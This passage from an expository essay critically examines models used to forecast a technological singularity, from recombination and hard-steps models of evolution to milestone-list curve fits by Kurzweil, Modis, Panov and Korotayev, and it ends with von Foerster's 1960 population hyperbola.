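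Losses change the outcome in a different way. When Steel and colleagues gave each item a 1% chance of disappearing in each unit of time, seven of ten simulated runs exploded and three lost every item. They proved that, with a constant loss rate, every run must eventually do one or the other. The model therefore cannot produce a society that keeps roughly the same number of tools forever, but this reflects its assumptions more than how societies behave. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) notes that a different assumption, adding ageing effects to recombination, can prevent a singularity in some cases.

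*Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) holds that the equation roughly fits the growing complexity of molecules over 13.8 billion years, living species over 4 billion and tools over 2.8 million. Steel and colleagues are more cautious. They say their model fits the growth in kinds of tool "at least qualitatively", from perhaps a dozen among early toolmakers to several hundred by about 15,000 years ago, thousands in Mesopotamia and billions today. They also acknowledge that a simpler model could produce a similar curve if outside changes, such as mass production and international trade, had raised the rate of innovation.

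The match in shape is weak evidence, since many processes can produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. The tool counts also depend on how finely people divide tools into kinds. An archaeologist who sorted modern products as coarsely as stone tools would count far fewer than billions.

Even if the equation were right, it would be hard to use it to date the explosion. Cortês and colleagues consider it "essentially impossible" to predict the explosion before it has begun. In one of their examples, which starts with two items, reducing the success rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 delays the explosion from step 85 to step 7,800. In another, items mostly change one at a time, and growth is almost perfectly exponential until combinations take over at around step 210. The main difficulty is that the plateau gives very little information about the success rates. Chance is a smaller problem.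 In the worked example of Steel and colleagues, the standard deviation of the explosion time is only about 5% of the average, so a forecaster who knew the success rates could predict the time fairly well.

### What people keep and lose

Real people in laboratory groups can also build on earlier work. Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Experimental models for testing hypotheses about cumulative cultural evolution*, asked participants to make a paper aeroplane that would fly as far as possible, or a spaghetti tower as tall as possible. The researchers kept replacing group members with newcomers, who could learn from the people still there. Later members produced better aeroplanes and taller towers. Such cumulative improvement need not accelerate, and physical limits can cap it, as the strength of spaghetti limits the height of a tower however much experience the group shares.

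How people share knowledge also affects innovation. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, had participants develop virtual medicines in a computer game. Two lines of research led to better medicines, and the best required combining products of both. In fully connected groups, people copied whoever was doing well, so everyone tended to pursue the same line. Partly connected groups of the same size kept more variety and developed complex solutions that the fully connected groups never found. The digital programs showed much the same pattern, doing best with only occasional contact between niches. More communication does not always speed up innovation, so we cannot assume that each improvement in communication, from writing to the internet, brought the next breakthrough closer.

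People can lose technology. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and by the time Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants had one of the simplest known toolkits. Older deposits contain bone tools and fish remains, but the Tasmanians later stopped making the tools and largely stopped eating fish.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explained these losses by population size. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners get lucky and surpass their teacher, and a larger population has more such learners. If a typical copy falls short by an amount a, and b measures how much copies vary, average skill changes in each generation by

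−a + b × (0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners and ln is the natural logarithm. If a is eight times b, skill improves only when N exceeds about 1,700. With 1,000 learners, average skill falls by about 0.5b per generation, and with 10,000 it rises by about 1.8b. On this account, isolation left Tasmanians with too few people to maintain their hardest skills.

In Henrich's formula, skill rises by the same amount in each generation if the population is constant and large enough. A tenfold increase in population adds only 2.3b to that amount, so progress keeps accelerating only if the population keeps multiplying.

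Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected this explanation, arguing that such models link population to complexity only under implausible conditions and that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence conflicts with the predictions. The assumption about copying is especially doubtful, because children in small societies learn many skills from their parents rather than from the best practitioner on the island. The Tasmanian losses may also have had other causes. For example, if people used bone points to make warm clothing, they may have needed fewer after the ice age. Henrich and several colleagues defended the models in a reply the same year.

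Researchers disagree about why the Tasmanian toolkit shrank, but either explanation complicates a simple story of progress. If Henrich is right, accumulation can reverse when a population shrinks or becomes isolated. If the Tasmanians dropped tools they no longer needed, their smaller toolkit wasn't necessarily worse, and counting tools is a poor way to measure progress.

Stone tools provide a much longer record. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began during the Middle Pleistocene*, counted the distinct procedures needed to make tools from different periods. From the tools of other primates and from toolmaking experiments, they estimated that individuals might manage 1 to 6 procedures without accumulated knowledge. Tools stayed within this range until about 1.8 million years ago. Between then and 600,000 years ago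 they required 4 to 7 procedures, barely more than the baseline, and after that they required 5 to 18. Paige and Perreault concluded that human ancestors probably depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago.

This is good evidence that later toolmakers relied on techniques they had inherited. The long plateau and later rise look like the curve from the recombination models, but toolmakers' brains grew considerably over the same 3.3 million years. The rise could reflect better learners, larger or better-connected groups, or techniques that made further techniques easier to invent. We can't separate these causes using stone tools alone, and the stone record doesn't include nearly everything people made from wood, hide and fibre.

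Dependence on earlier stages is easier to establish than acceleration because researchers can test it with a single comparison. For example, EQU does not evolve without rewards for simpler functions, and the larger adders do not appear without the full adder. To establish acceleration, researchers would need to count innovations in the same way over a long period and show that earlier innovations, rather than a larger population or a change in the innovators themselves, had raised the rate.

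## Probability models of the timing of evolution

Experimenters can rerun a digital population fifty times and count how often a function evolves, but life on Earth has only one known history. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the timing of that history is evidence of how improbable it was. Mills and colleagues explain that he started from a coincidence between the Earth's age when people appeared, nearly 5 billion years, and the total time the Sun will burn hydrogen, about 10 billion years. When people appeared depended mostly on biology, while the Sun's lifetime depends mostly on nuclear physics, so there is no obvious reason for the two figures to be within a factor of about two of each other.

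Carter considered how long a planet like the Earth would take, on average, to produce intelligent observers if it stayed habitable forever. Nobody knows this average. If it were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, people should have appeared much earlier. It could be about the same as the Sun's lifetime, but that would be a fluke. Carter therefore preferred the idea that it is much longer. Most habitable planets would then never produce observers, and the few that did would usually do so late in the time before their stars made them uninhabitable. Observers should therefore expect to find, as we do, that they evolved late in their planet's habitable period.

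This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only look back on histories that produced observers.

### Why hard steps are evenly spaced

Carter assumed that evolution had to pass through several hard steps, each with an expected waiting time much longer than the planet stays habitable. If the expected wait for a step is 100 billion years, the chance that it happens in any given billion years is about 1%. More generally, if the expected wait is a, the chance that the step happens within a much shorter time t is about t/a. The chance that n such steps all happen in the required order by time t is therefore about

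P(t) = tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

The n! is the number of orders in which the steps could occur, only one of which works. *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* criticises Carter's original estimate for treating the steps as independent, which makes success look more likely than it is. Including the n! doesn't change the timing, though. Among planets that complete every step within a habitable window of length T, the share that have finished by time t is P(t)/P(T). The n! and the waiting times cancel in this ratio, leaving (t/T)ⁿ.

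The steps' difficulties cancel out because a hard step is about equally likely to happen at any point in the window, whether its expected wait is 100 billion years or a trillion. The harder step just succeeds less often. On successful planets, the steps are therefore spread like n points placed at random on a line. Such points divide the line into n + 1 pieces with the same average length, so the expected gap between steps is T/(n + 1), as is the expected time between the last step and the end of the window.

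Suppose there are five hard steps and Earth stays habitable for 5.4 billion years. On planets that complete all five steps in time, the expected gap is 5.4/6, or 0.9 billion years, so on average the steps happen after 0.9, 1.8, 2.7, 3.6 and 4.5 billion years. This leaves 0.9 billion years at the end, which is close to our position. If the expected wait for each step is 100 billion years, only about 4 planets in a billion complete all five. Making one step a million times harder makes success a million times rarer, but the expected gaps on successful planets are still 0.9 billion years.

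Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, argued that life's early appearance on Earth need not mean that life starts easily. If several hard steps had to follow, the origin of life would usually have to come early on any planet with observers, however improbable it was. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote his analogy of a person with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The expected times range from 0.01 hours for the easiest lock to 100 hours for the hardest. Among people who open all five within the hour, the easiest locks still take very little time, but the three hardest all take about equally long.

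Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953, because a tumour may need several rare mutations. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) reports that studies have confirmed the power law the model predicts for the timing of cancer. This is good evidence that the model can describe a real process, but it is harder to test on evolution because researchers can observe many patients but only one inhabited planet.

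Estimates of the number of hard steps have risen as estimates of the habitable window have shrunk. Carter first suggested one or two, because people seemed to have arrived halfway through a 10-billion-year window. With five hard steps, only about 3% of successful planets would finish by then. Later climate research suggested that the brightening Sun would make the Earth too hot in about a billion years. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, therefore cut the window to about 6 billion years and estimated four to eight steps, with six perhaps the best fit. Watson (2008) preferred four. The arrival date can't determine the number, because even with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years left, Hanson calculated that 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as the Earth did.

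### What the model implies about the next step

The model does not predict acceleration, because the expected gaps are equal. Any order of long and short gaps is equally likely, so four successive gaps will get steadily shorter by chance in 1 case out of 24. Individual gaps also vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.76 billion years in the five-step example, almost as large as the average.

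Evenly spaced transitions are weaker support for the hard-steps model than they might seem. Mills and colleagues' sequence runs from the origin of life through oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes and animals to humans. They grant that the fairly even gaps between these transitions make the model more plausible, but the model would seldom produce gaps this even. The longest of their four gaps is at most three times the shortest, which would happen with random gaps only about one time in ten. Researchers also have some freedom in choosing which transitions to count as candidate steps. Carter settled on six steps partly because a published list of four intermediate transitions had about the right spacing.

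The gaps between steps could shrink if catastrophes sometimes undid earlier steps. Shulman and Bostrom point out that planets where observers evolved would then tend to have passed through the vulnerable steps quickly, before a catastrophe could undo them. Those observers could see an apparent acceleration in their past even though nothing had made later steps easier.

The model also can't be extended through human history. In the five-step example, the chance that the last two steps are within 6 million years of each other is about 0.6%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there has probably been at most one hard step since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Farming and industry came within about 10,000 years of each other, so they were almost certainly not both hard steps, and the model gives no rate for such changes. Hanson later analysed them separately, as changes in the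 economy's growth mode.

A second consequence is more damaging to the argument from past transitions. Observers always look back on an unbroken run of successes, because they wouldn't exist if any necessary step had failed, but their existence doesn't make the next step more likely. For example, someone who saw five steps about 0.9 billion years apart would be wrong to expect a sixth after a similar interval if all six steps have expected waits of 100 billion years. The chance of the sixth happening in the next 0.9 billion years would be less than 1%.

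The earlier successes are poor evidence that the next step is easy, and so poor evidence that another leap will come, but this doesn't show that the next step is hard. The problem is less serious for steam engines than for eukaryotes, because people could have wondered about the future even if steam engines had never been invented.

### How improbable were the steps?

Carter assumed that some steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, instead fixed the number of steps and estimated how hard each one was. Their largest model includes four transitions, the origins of life, eukaryotes, sex and human intelligence. They began by treating every order of magnitude of the expected wait for a transition as equally likely, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up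 to 10 billion billion years. They then updated these probabilities using the dates of the transitions, correcting for observers existing only on planets where every transition happened.

The dates can rule out very short expected waits, but not very long ones. For example, if a transition took a billion years, its expected wait was probably not 100 million years. Very long waits can't be ruled out because once the expected wait is much longer than the window, making it longer still does not change the dates that observers would see. Before the update, there was an 18% probability that the rates would give a planet more than a 1% chance of completing all four transitions in time. Afterwards, that probability was 0.03%.

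Much of this result comes from the starting assumption. The allowed waits span 24 orders of magnitude, about nine of which are longer than the Earth's habitable lifetime. The dates rule out most of the short waits, so the probability is concentrated in those nine. If Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had capped the wait at about 16 billion years, 10% of the probability would have fallen on rates that give a planet more than a 10% chance of success.

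They call limits this low unrealistic, since a transition might require a specific combination of many rare changes. That is a fair objection to a limit of 16 billion years, but a limit of 10 billion billion years is also arbitrary, as they acknowledge. It is safer to conclude that the dates are compatible with extremely improbable transitions. Whether the transitions were likely to have been that improbable depends mainly on one's prior beliefs.

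Evidence that a transition happened twice independently would show much more strongly than an earlier date that it isn't extremely unlikely. By one count, multicellularity evolved more than 40 times, so it can't be astronomically unlikely. But finding eukaryotes 3 billion years old wouldn't rule out an expected wait of more than a trillion years for eukaryotes to evolve.

The model also makes a prediction about red dwarfs, small stars that can last a trillion years. With four hard steps, a planet that stays habitable 100 times as long as the Earth has about 100⁴, or 100 million, times the chance of producing observers. If red dwarfs' planets were as suitable for life as ours, most observers should live there. Since we don't, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that something makes those planets less habitable by a factor of more than 10,000. Climate models might be able to test this.

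### Waiting for the environment

Carter found it hard to see why observers should have arrived much later than biology alone required. Mills and colleagues reply that researchers who study the Earth's history can easily think of reasons, and their main example is oxygen. The air contained almost none until 2.4–2.2 billion years ago, and levels didn't settle near today's until 420–400 million years ago. People need at least 53–59% of the present level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88%. By this estimate, the Earth was unsuitable for humans for the first 91% of its history. Eukaryotes needed much less oxygen, but even they probably couldn't have evolved during the first half of the Earth's history.

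On this view, there may have been no hard steps. Each transition could have been fairly likely once the environment allowed it, and humans evolved late because the Earth became suitable for them late.

Mills and colleagues also need to explain why some transitions seem to have happened only once, since a single occurrence suggests improbability. Other lineages may have made the same transition and gone extinct, as *Paulinella* might have if that amoeba had lived a billion years earlier. The first lineage to succeed may also have prevented others from making the same transition. For example, bacteria evolved two chemically different systems for living on light. Modelling suggests that each does best under a different trade-off, so the two can coexist while preventing similar systems from becoming established. In other cases, a successful lineage may have destroyed the conditions in which it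 arose. Life probably began when the air had no oxygen, and its descendants later added it.

Carter had already argued that the rise of oxygen was a result of evolution. If oxygen increased because of a hard biological step, the long wait for oxygen is part of the wait for that step. Mills and colleagues answer that, once oxygen-producing photosynthesis existed, the rise may have been bound to happen eventually. They acknowledge that a version of the hard-steps model could still be correct if the rise was instead a lucky geological event.

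Oxygen doesn't explain the whole delay. Humans appeared about 400 million years after oxygen levels were high enough for them, and the oldest fossils with eukaryotic features are some 550 million years younger than the first lasting rise in oxygen. Some estimates also suggest there was enough oxygen for animals hundreds of millions of years before their first fossils. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version of their model in which high oxygen had to come before land vertebrates, and land vertebrates before intelligence. It still gave more than 60% probability to rates so low that intelligent life had less than a 1 in a trillion chance of evolving, although this result also depends on their starting assumption.

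Mills and colleagues propose testing the hard-steps model, which they do not claim to have refuted, by checking whether the transitions were really unique and when Earth first provided the conditions each one needed. Telescope observations of other planets could provide a more independent test. If the origin of life was a hard step, few Earth-like planets should have gases produced by life. If photosynthesis was the hard step, simple life might be common but oxygen-rich air rare. If there were no hard steps, oxygen-rich air and signs of technology should both be common on older Earth-like planets.

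If Mills and colleagues are right, the past suggests that new stages follow when conditions allow. But the environmental changes they describe took hundreds of millions of years, so those changes can't be used to predict when a technological transition will happen.

### From evolved intelligence to artificial intelligence

Another argument about AI from evolution is more direct and does not rely on a sequence of transitions. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers can probably produce it too, and before long. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds and insects achieved long before people did.

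Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument. In one, the success of a blind process suggests that the problem isn't too difficult for engineers, whatever method they use. In the other, engineers could repeat the search by running evolution on computers. For this second version, they imagined running a billion years of evolution in one year while simulating about 10²⁵ neurons, roughly the number in all living animals. They estimated that this would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, although their own inputs imply a lower end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce the requirement by 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

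Both versions assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, but human existence alone may not support this assumption. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced human-level intelligence, every civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet. Engineers might then be trying to solve a problem that evolution solved only through extraordinary luck.

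The strength of this objection depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers dispute. Suppose a fair coin toss creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in their own numbered room. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the people who exist, so heads and tails are equally likely before you know your room number. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours possibilities with more observers. Tails is then 100 times as likely as heads before you know your room number, and the two are equally likely once you learn you are in one of the first ten rooms.

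On the self-sampling assumption, the fact that we evolved doesn't show whether intelligence is hard or easy to evolve, because every civilisation observes that it evolved. The self-indication assumption strongly favours easy evolution, since easy evolution would produce far more observers. This assumption would also undermine Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' conclusion that intelligent life is rare. But it has the strange consequence that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. This is a good reason not to base a forecast about AI on the self-indication assumption alone.

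Evidence from other lineages is less affected by observer selection, because observers could exist whether or not those lineages evolved intelligence. Octopuses evolved learning and tool use separately from us, and our last common ancestor was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom take this as evidence that such abilities were not extremely hard to evolve once simple nervous systems existed. Evolving the nervous system itself may still have required great luck, and so may the step from octopus-level to human-level intelligence. The absence of other living species with human-level intelligence is weak evidence that it is hard to evolve, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from doing so.

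The timing of evolution also limits how many hard steps could have led to human intelligence. Humans appeared about a billion years before the end of Earth's habitable window, whereas with a hundred hard steps, intelligence would usually appear within the last few tens of millions of years. So observation selection effects can't have hidden a long series of lucky steps, and at most one is likely to have occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This moderately supports the argument that engineers can build human-level AI. But the model doesn't limit how hard each step was, and a single step could have been hard enough to make human intelligence almost unique.

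## Lists of milestones and the curves fitted to them

The hard-steps model predicts evenly spaced transitions and cannot be extended to farming or industry. Some writers instead put milestones from biology and human history on a single list, from the origin of life to the computer, and find that the intervals between them shrink in a regular pattern. They extend this pattern to predict when the next transition will come or when the pattern must end.

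The American historian Henry Adams tried to fit a mathematical law to the history of human thought in a 1909 essay, which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He pictured thought as a current that changes phase as it speeds up, much as ice becomes water and then steam. He estimated that society's power and speed were a thousand times greater in 1900 than in 1800, and he rejected a comet falling towards the Sun as a model because no comet accelerates that much. He instead borrowed a "law of squares" from electricity, under which each phase moves at the square of the previous phase's speed and lasts for the square root of the previous phase's length.

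In Adams's scheme, the length of each phase of history in years is the square root of the length of the phase before it. He dated the Mechanical Phase from 1600 to 1900, so he inferred that the Religious Phase before it had lasted 90,000 years. The Electric Phase would last about 17.5 years and end in 1917, and an Ethereal Phase of about four years would then bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase lasted another century, the limit would come in about 2025. Adams left open whether a long standstill would follow or people would gain control of cosmic forces.

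Adams's dates depend on the unit of time. The Mechanical Phase lasted 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the Electric Phase would have lasted 60 months and ended in 1905, before he finished the essay. If he had used centuries, it would last until 2073. Repeated square roots also approach one, so if Adams had continued his series in years, the later phases would have shrunk toward one year each. His successors avoided both problems by using a constant ratio between intervals.

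### One curve for life and technology

Kurzweil set out his "law of accelerating returns" in a 2001 essay and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to this law, each technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, but a successor then takes over on a steeper curve, so progress as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a critical study of such forecasts, note that he extends the law back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. His charts plot how long ago each milestone happened against how long the next one took to arrive. When both scales are logarithmic, so that each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten, the points fall close to a straight line. Kurzweil expects a singularity in about 2045, but he did not calculate that date from the charts.

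One of the charts uses dates from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who drew a different conclusion from them. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) used thirteen sets of milestones between the Big Bang and the present. Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all his milestones were equally important. On these assumptions, a milestone followed by another 50 years later added ten times as much complexity as one followed by another 500 years later. Modis did not measure complexity separately, so his figure for it is one divided by the interval, in arbitrary units.

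Modis fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to these values. He preferred the logistic because of "the quality of the fits and common sense", and concluded that change was already about as fast as it would ever be. The term "exponential" can mislead here because he plotted complexity against each milestone's number, not its date. If each interval between milestones is a fixed fraction of the one before, the curve is exponential when plotted against number but hyperbolic when plotted against date. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that his data could be the first half of a logistic curve or an approach to a singularity.

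The Russian physicist Alexander Panov found the hyperbolic pattern independently. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, listed 19 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the information revolution of 1950, and fitted the formula

tₙ = t* − T/aⁿ

Here tₙ is the date of the nth revolution, T is the length of the whole process, a is the factor by which intervals shrink, and t* is the singularity date. The best fit gave a = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15 years.

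Panov conceded that there is no exact method for choosing the revolutions, and that the formula cannot support serious predictions about the far future. He was more interested in extending it into the past. One step before the origin of life, it implies 5–7 billion years of chemical evolution, which is longer than the Earth has existed. But he cites evidence suggesting that this stage took less than 200 million years on Earth. Panov inferred that life began on older planets and travelled here. A more cautious reading is that the formula failed when he applied it to an interval outside the list.

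Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, analysed both lists the same way. For each event, he divided one by the number of years until the next, which gives a rate in milestones per year. He then looked for the singularity date that made a hyperbola fit these rates best. In the table, x is the number of years left before that date, and an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

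| Analysis | Events | Fitted curve | Fit | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Several lists, including one from Modis | None | None | 2045, not from a fit |
| Modis | Thirteen sets, mainly from Western science and reference works | Logistic, by milestone number | Better than exponential, in his judgement | None; fastest change around 2000 |
| Panov | 19 events from palaeontology and Russian histories | Intervals shrink by a factor of 2.67 | Close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale | 2004 ± 15 |
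| Korotayev, using Modis's events | 27 | 2.054/x^1.003 | R² = 0.9989 | 2029 |
| Korotayev, using Panov's events | 20 | 1.886/x^1.01 | R² = 0.9991 | 2027 |

Both of Korotayev's formulas are close to 2/x milestones per year, where x is the number of years before the singularity date. This gives about one milestone per century 200 years before that date, and one per millennium 2,000 years before it.

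The agreement between 2027 and 2029 makes the date look more certain than it is. Panov's own method gave 2004 for nearly the same list from which Korotayev got 2027. Other extrapolations range from 1981, in a calculation by Sergey Grinchenko, to about 2040, in Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*.

Korotayev reads the date as a turning point after which change slows, not as a moment of infinitely fast change. He thinks the slowdown has already begun, a view he repeated in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025). His main reason is that world population followed a similar hyperbola, which Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had fitted in 1960, but fell away from it in the 1970s. This evidence comes from outside the lists, and the hyperbola alone can't be used to predict what happens after the trend breaks.

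### Why the intervals run out

The singularity date follows from the way the intervals shrink. Suppose the last interval was D years and each interval is shorter than the one before by a factor a. The remaining intervals add up to

S = D/a + D/a² + D/a³ + …

Multiplying both sides by a gives aS = D + S, so

S = D/(a − 1)

If D is 40 years and a is 2.67, the next four intervals last about 15, 5.6, 2.1 and 0.8 years. The infinitely many intervals still to come add up to only 40/1.67, or about 24 years.

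Forty years is a realistic value for D. The Russian version of Panov's list ends with the information revolution in 1950 and the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, so by this calculation every remaining milestone should have arrived by about 2015.

The total stays between 22 and 26 years if the ratio a varies within Panov's margin of error. At his ratio, the predicted singularity always follows the last entry by about 0.6 times the last interval. Anyone whose list ends with intervals of a few decades will therefore predict a singularity at most a few decades away.

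### How a list can create its own singularity

Suppose a list has one event for every factor of ten in age, with events 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The intervals are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so each is a tenth of the one before. By the formula, the remaining intervals add up to 90/(10 − 1), or 10 years. The last event was 10 years ago, so the predicted singularity is today. A list made the same way in 1500 would have given a date of 1500.

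Naming more events changes the ratio but not the date. Seven events for every factor of a thousand make a about 2.68, almost exactly Panov's value. More generally, if each event is r times as old as the next, the rate that Korotayev plots is

r/(r − 1) ÷ age

This is a hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1 and a singularity at the time the list was written, and it appears as a straight line on a chart like Kurzweil's. A lister can produce it by dividing the past more finely as it gets closer to the present, even if nothing accelerated.

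This habit, a form of recency bias, is easy to fall into because recent events left more records and people can still see their effects. Panov first presented his results in November 2003, and his singularity date was 2004. Korotayev's dates are 24 to 29 years later than the present for which the lists were made, so the fitted dates don't always match the lists' present exactly. But people may also hesitate to name events from the last few decades before their importance is clear, which leaves a gap at the end of a list and makes the fitted date later.

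The high R² values are weaker evidence for the fitted curves than they seem. Panov's events span about eight powers of ten, and the interval after each one is between about 40% and 80% of the time from that event to 2027. On a scale that long, this variation barely affects the fit. Events placed at random on a logarithmic scale, as densely as on Panov's list, would typically give an R² of about 0.97.

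The people who compile these lists also decide which events to group together. Modis's 2002 list has a single entry, at 54.6 million years ago, for the first primates and the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, although Panov dates the extinction to 66 million years ago. Another entry, for 1950, covers nuclear energy, the Second World War, the transistor, the structure of DNA and Sputnik. If Modis had listed these five separately, the list would have had several gaps of a few years followed by one of nearly four decades, and it would no longer have shown steady acceleration.

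The curve also depends little on the dates and order of the milestones. In the 2002 list, *Homo sapiens* appears 555,000 years ago and people domesticate fire 325,000 years ago. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) reverses the order and puts fire 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* 300,000 years ago, but the intervals between milestones still shrink towards the present.

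### Do independent lists confirm the pattern?

Defenders of the pattern reply that separate researchers have found it. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, cites Australian, Russian and American calculations that he says place a turning point near the middle of the century. Korotayev, who also believes in the pattern, disputes this account, noting that the Australian, Graeme Snooks, calculated no singularity date, Kurzweil made no formal extrapolation, and Panov calculated a date of 2004.

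Korotayev makes a better argument from independence. He too distrusted the choice and dating of the milestones, until he found that Modis's and Panov's lists produced almost the same formula. Modis and Panov worked without knowing of each other, and the Russian version of Panov's list shares no sources with Modis's. Only the origin of life has the same name and roughly the same date on both lists.

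This rules out copying, but not a shared habit of dividing the recent past more finely. The differences between the lists make that explanation more plausible. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis and Panov mostly name different events. If life passed through one true sequence of equally important stages, at least one list is wrong about much of it, yet both give the same curve. We would expect this if the curve came mainly from how listers choose to space their milestones. The lists agree better on recent history, where both include farming, writing, the age of Buddha, the fall of Rome, the Renaissance and the industrial revolution. These are standard textbook periods, and they strongly affect the singularity date.

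Korotayev also cites Alexey Fomin's calculations that world population rose 2.5 to 2.8 times between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, about the same factor by which the intervals shrank. A larger population contains more potential inventors, so population growth could be part of what caused the intervals to shrink. But the match doesn't independently confirm the list, because if population is inversely proportional to the time left before 2027, it will rise 2.67 times between the entries of any list that keeps dividing that time by 2.67.

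History may still have accelerated, and people may name more events from recent times because more important things have happened recently. Only a count that uses the same criteria for every period could settle this. Panov came closest by using a published set of signs for recognising revolutions, but he offered his list as a hypothesis.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The competing curves gave different dates for the milestones after the internet, which Modis places in 1995, and several of those dates have passed. The first and last rows of this table come from Modis's update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The middle row comes from applying Korotayev's formula literally, which Korotayev himself does not do.

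| Curve | Next milestones after 1995 |
|---|---|
| Exponential by milestone number | 2008, 2015, 2018 |
| Korotayev's hyperbola for Modis's events | 2012, 2020, 2024 |
| Logistic | About 2033 |

Modis saw no milestones in 2008, 2015 or 2018. Modis (2012) also calculated that the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century, a forecast that looks plainly wrong. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as a milestone about as important as the internet, and he dates it to 2023 in his 2026 paper. That date is 15 years after the exponential's first date, 2008, and 10 years before the logistic's, 2033.

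The logistic did better, but Modis was judging his own forecasts. Someone who favoured the exponential could propose as milestones the smartphone (2007), CRISPR gene editing (2012) and the transformer (2017), the network design behind today's language models. Modis could reply that these are smaller than the internet or belong in one cluster, and there is no agreed standard for deciding who is right.

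After Modis added AI to his list, his new logistic fit put the next milestone at around 2050, with complexity declining after that. Its R² is 0.980, but the evidence for a slowdown is weak. The R² mostly reflects the last four points, because the complexity values for the first nine intervals are all less than a tenth of the largest. The last four intervals are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. If Modis had dated AI to 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, the last interval would have been 17 years and the levelling-off much less clear.

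He also argues for a peak by analogy with physics. Coffee with cream on top is easy to describe, and so is the uniform mixture at the end, but the swirls in between are complex. He suggests that society's complexity may likewise rise and then fall. Even if the analogy holds, it gives no reason to think the peak is now rather than a thousand years away.

These curves are almost entirely about when a transition will come. The method assumes that milestones are equally important, so it can't show that AI will be a larger leap than the internet. It also doesn't indicate that AI will be the cause, because the formula gives the same date whatever the next milestone is.

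The political scientists Fisher and Severini object that Kurzweil and Modis argue about which curve to use but both assume that a single curve can describe events with very different causes. Many historians would share this criticism. Someone has to supply the important events before fitting the curve, so the curve can't explain why they happened. For instance, the formula includes nothing about what caused the printing press.

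They also doubt that S-curves are as universal as Modis believes. Logistic curves suit quantities with a natural ceiling, such as the share of people who use the internet, but forecasts of even these quantities can fail. In 2005, Modis expected internet use to level off at about 72%, although he called the forecast notional. Fisher and Severini put the US figure at around 92% and rising. Nobody knows whether history as a whole has a ceiling or where it would be.

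A trend can be useful for prediction before anyone can explain it, if it is measured consistently. Sailors predicted tides from past records long before Newton explained them, and they recorded high water in much the same way each time. Milestone lists lack a consistent measure. Population and economic output are more promising because researchers can estimate them without first deciding which events were turning points.

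## Long-run records of population and economic output

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted this formula to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero at 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, when the formula gives an infinite population. They called this date "doomsday", evidently as a joke, and gave it a margin of 5.5 years. But the formula fitted well, with a typical error of about 7%, and they had a reason for its shape. Animal populations grow more slowly when crowded because the animals compete for food, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might be better at overcoming the hazards of nature and grow faster.

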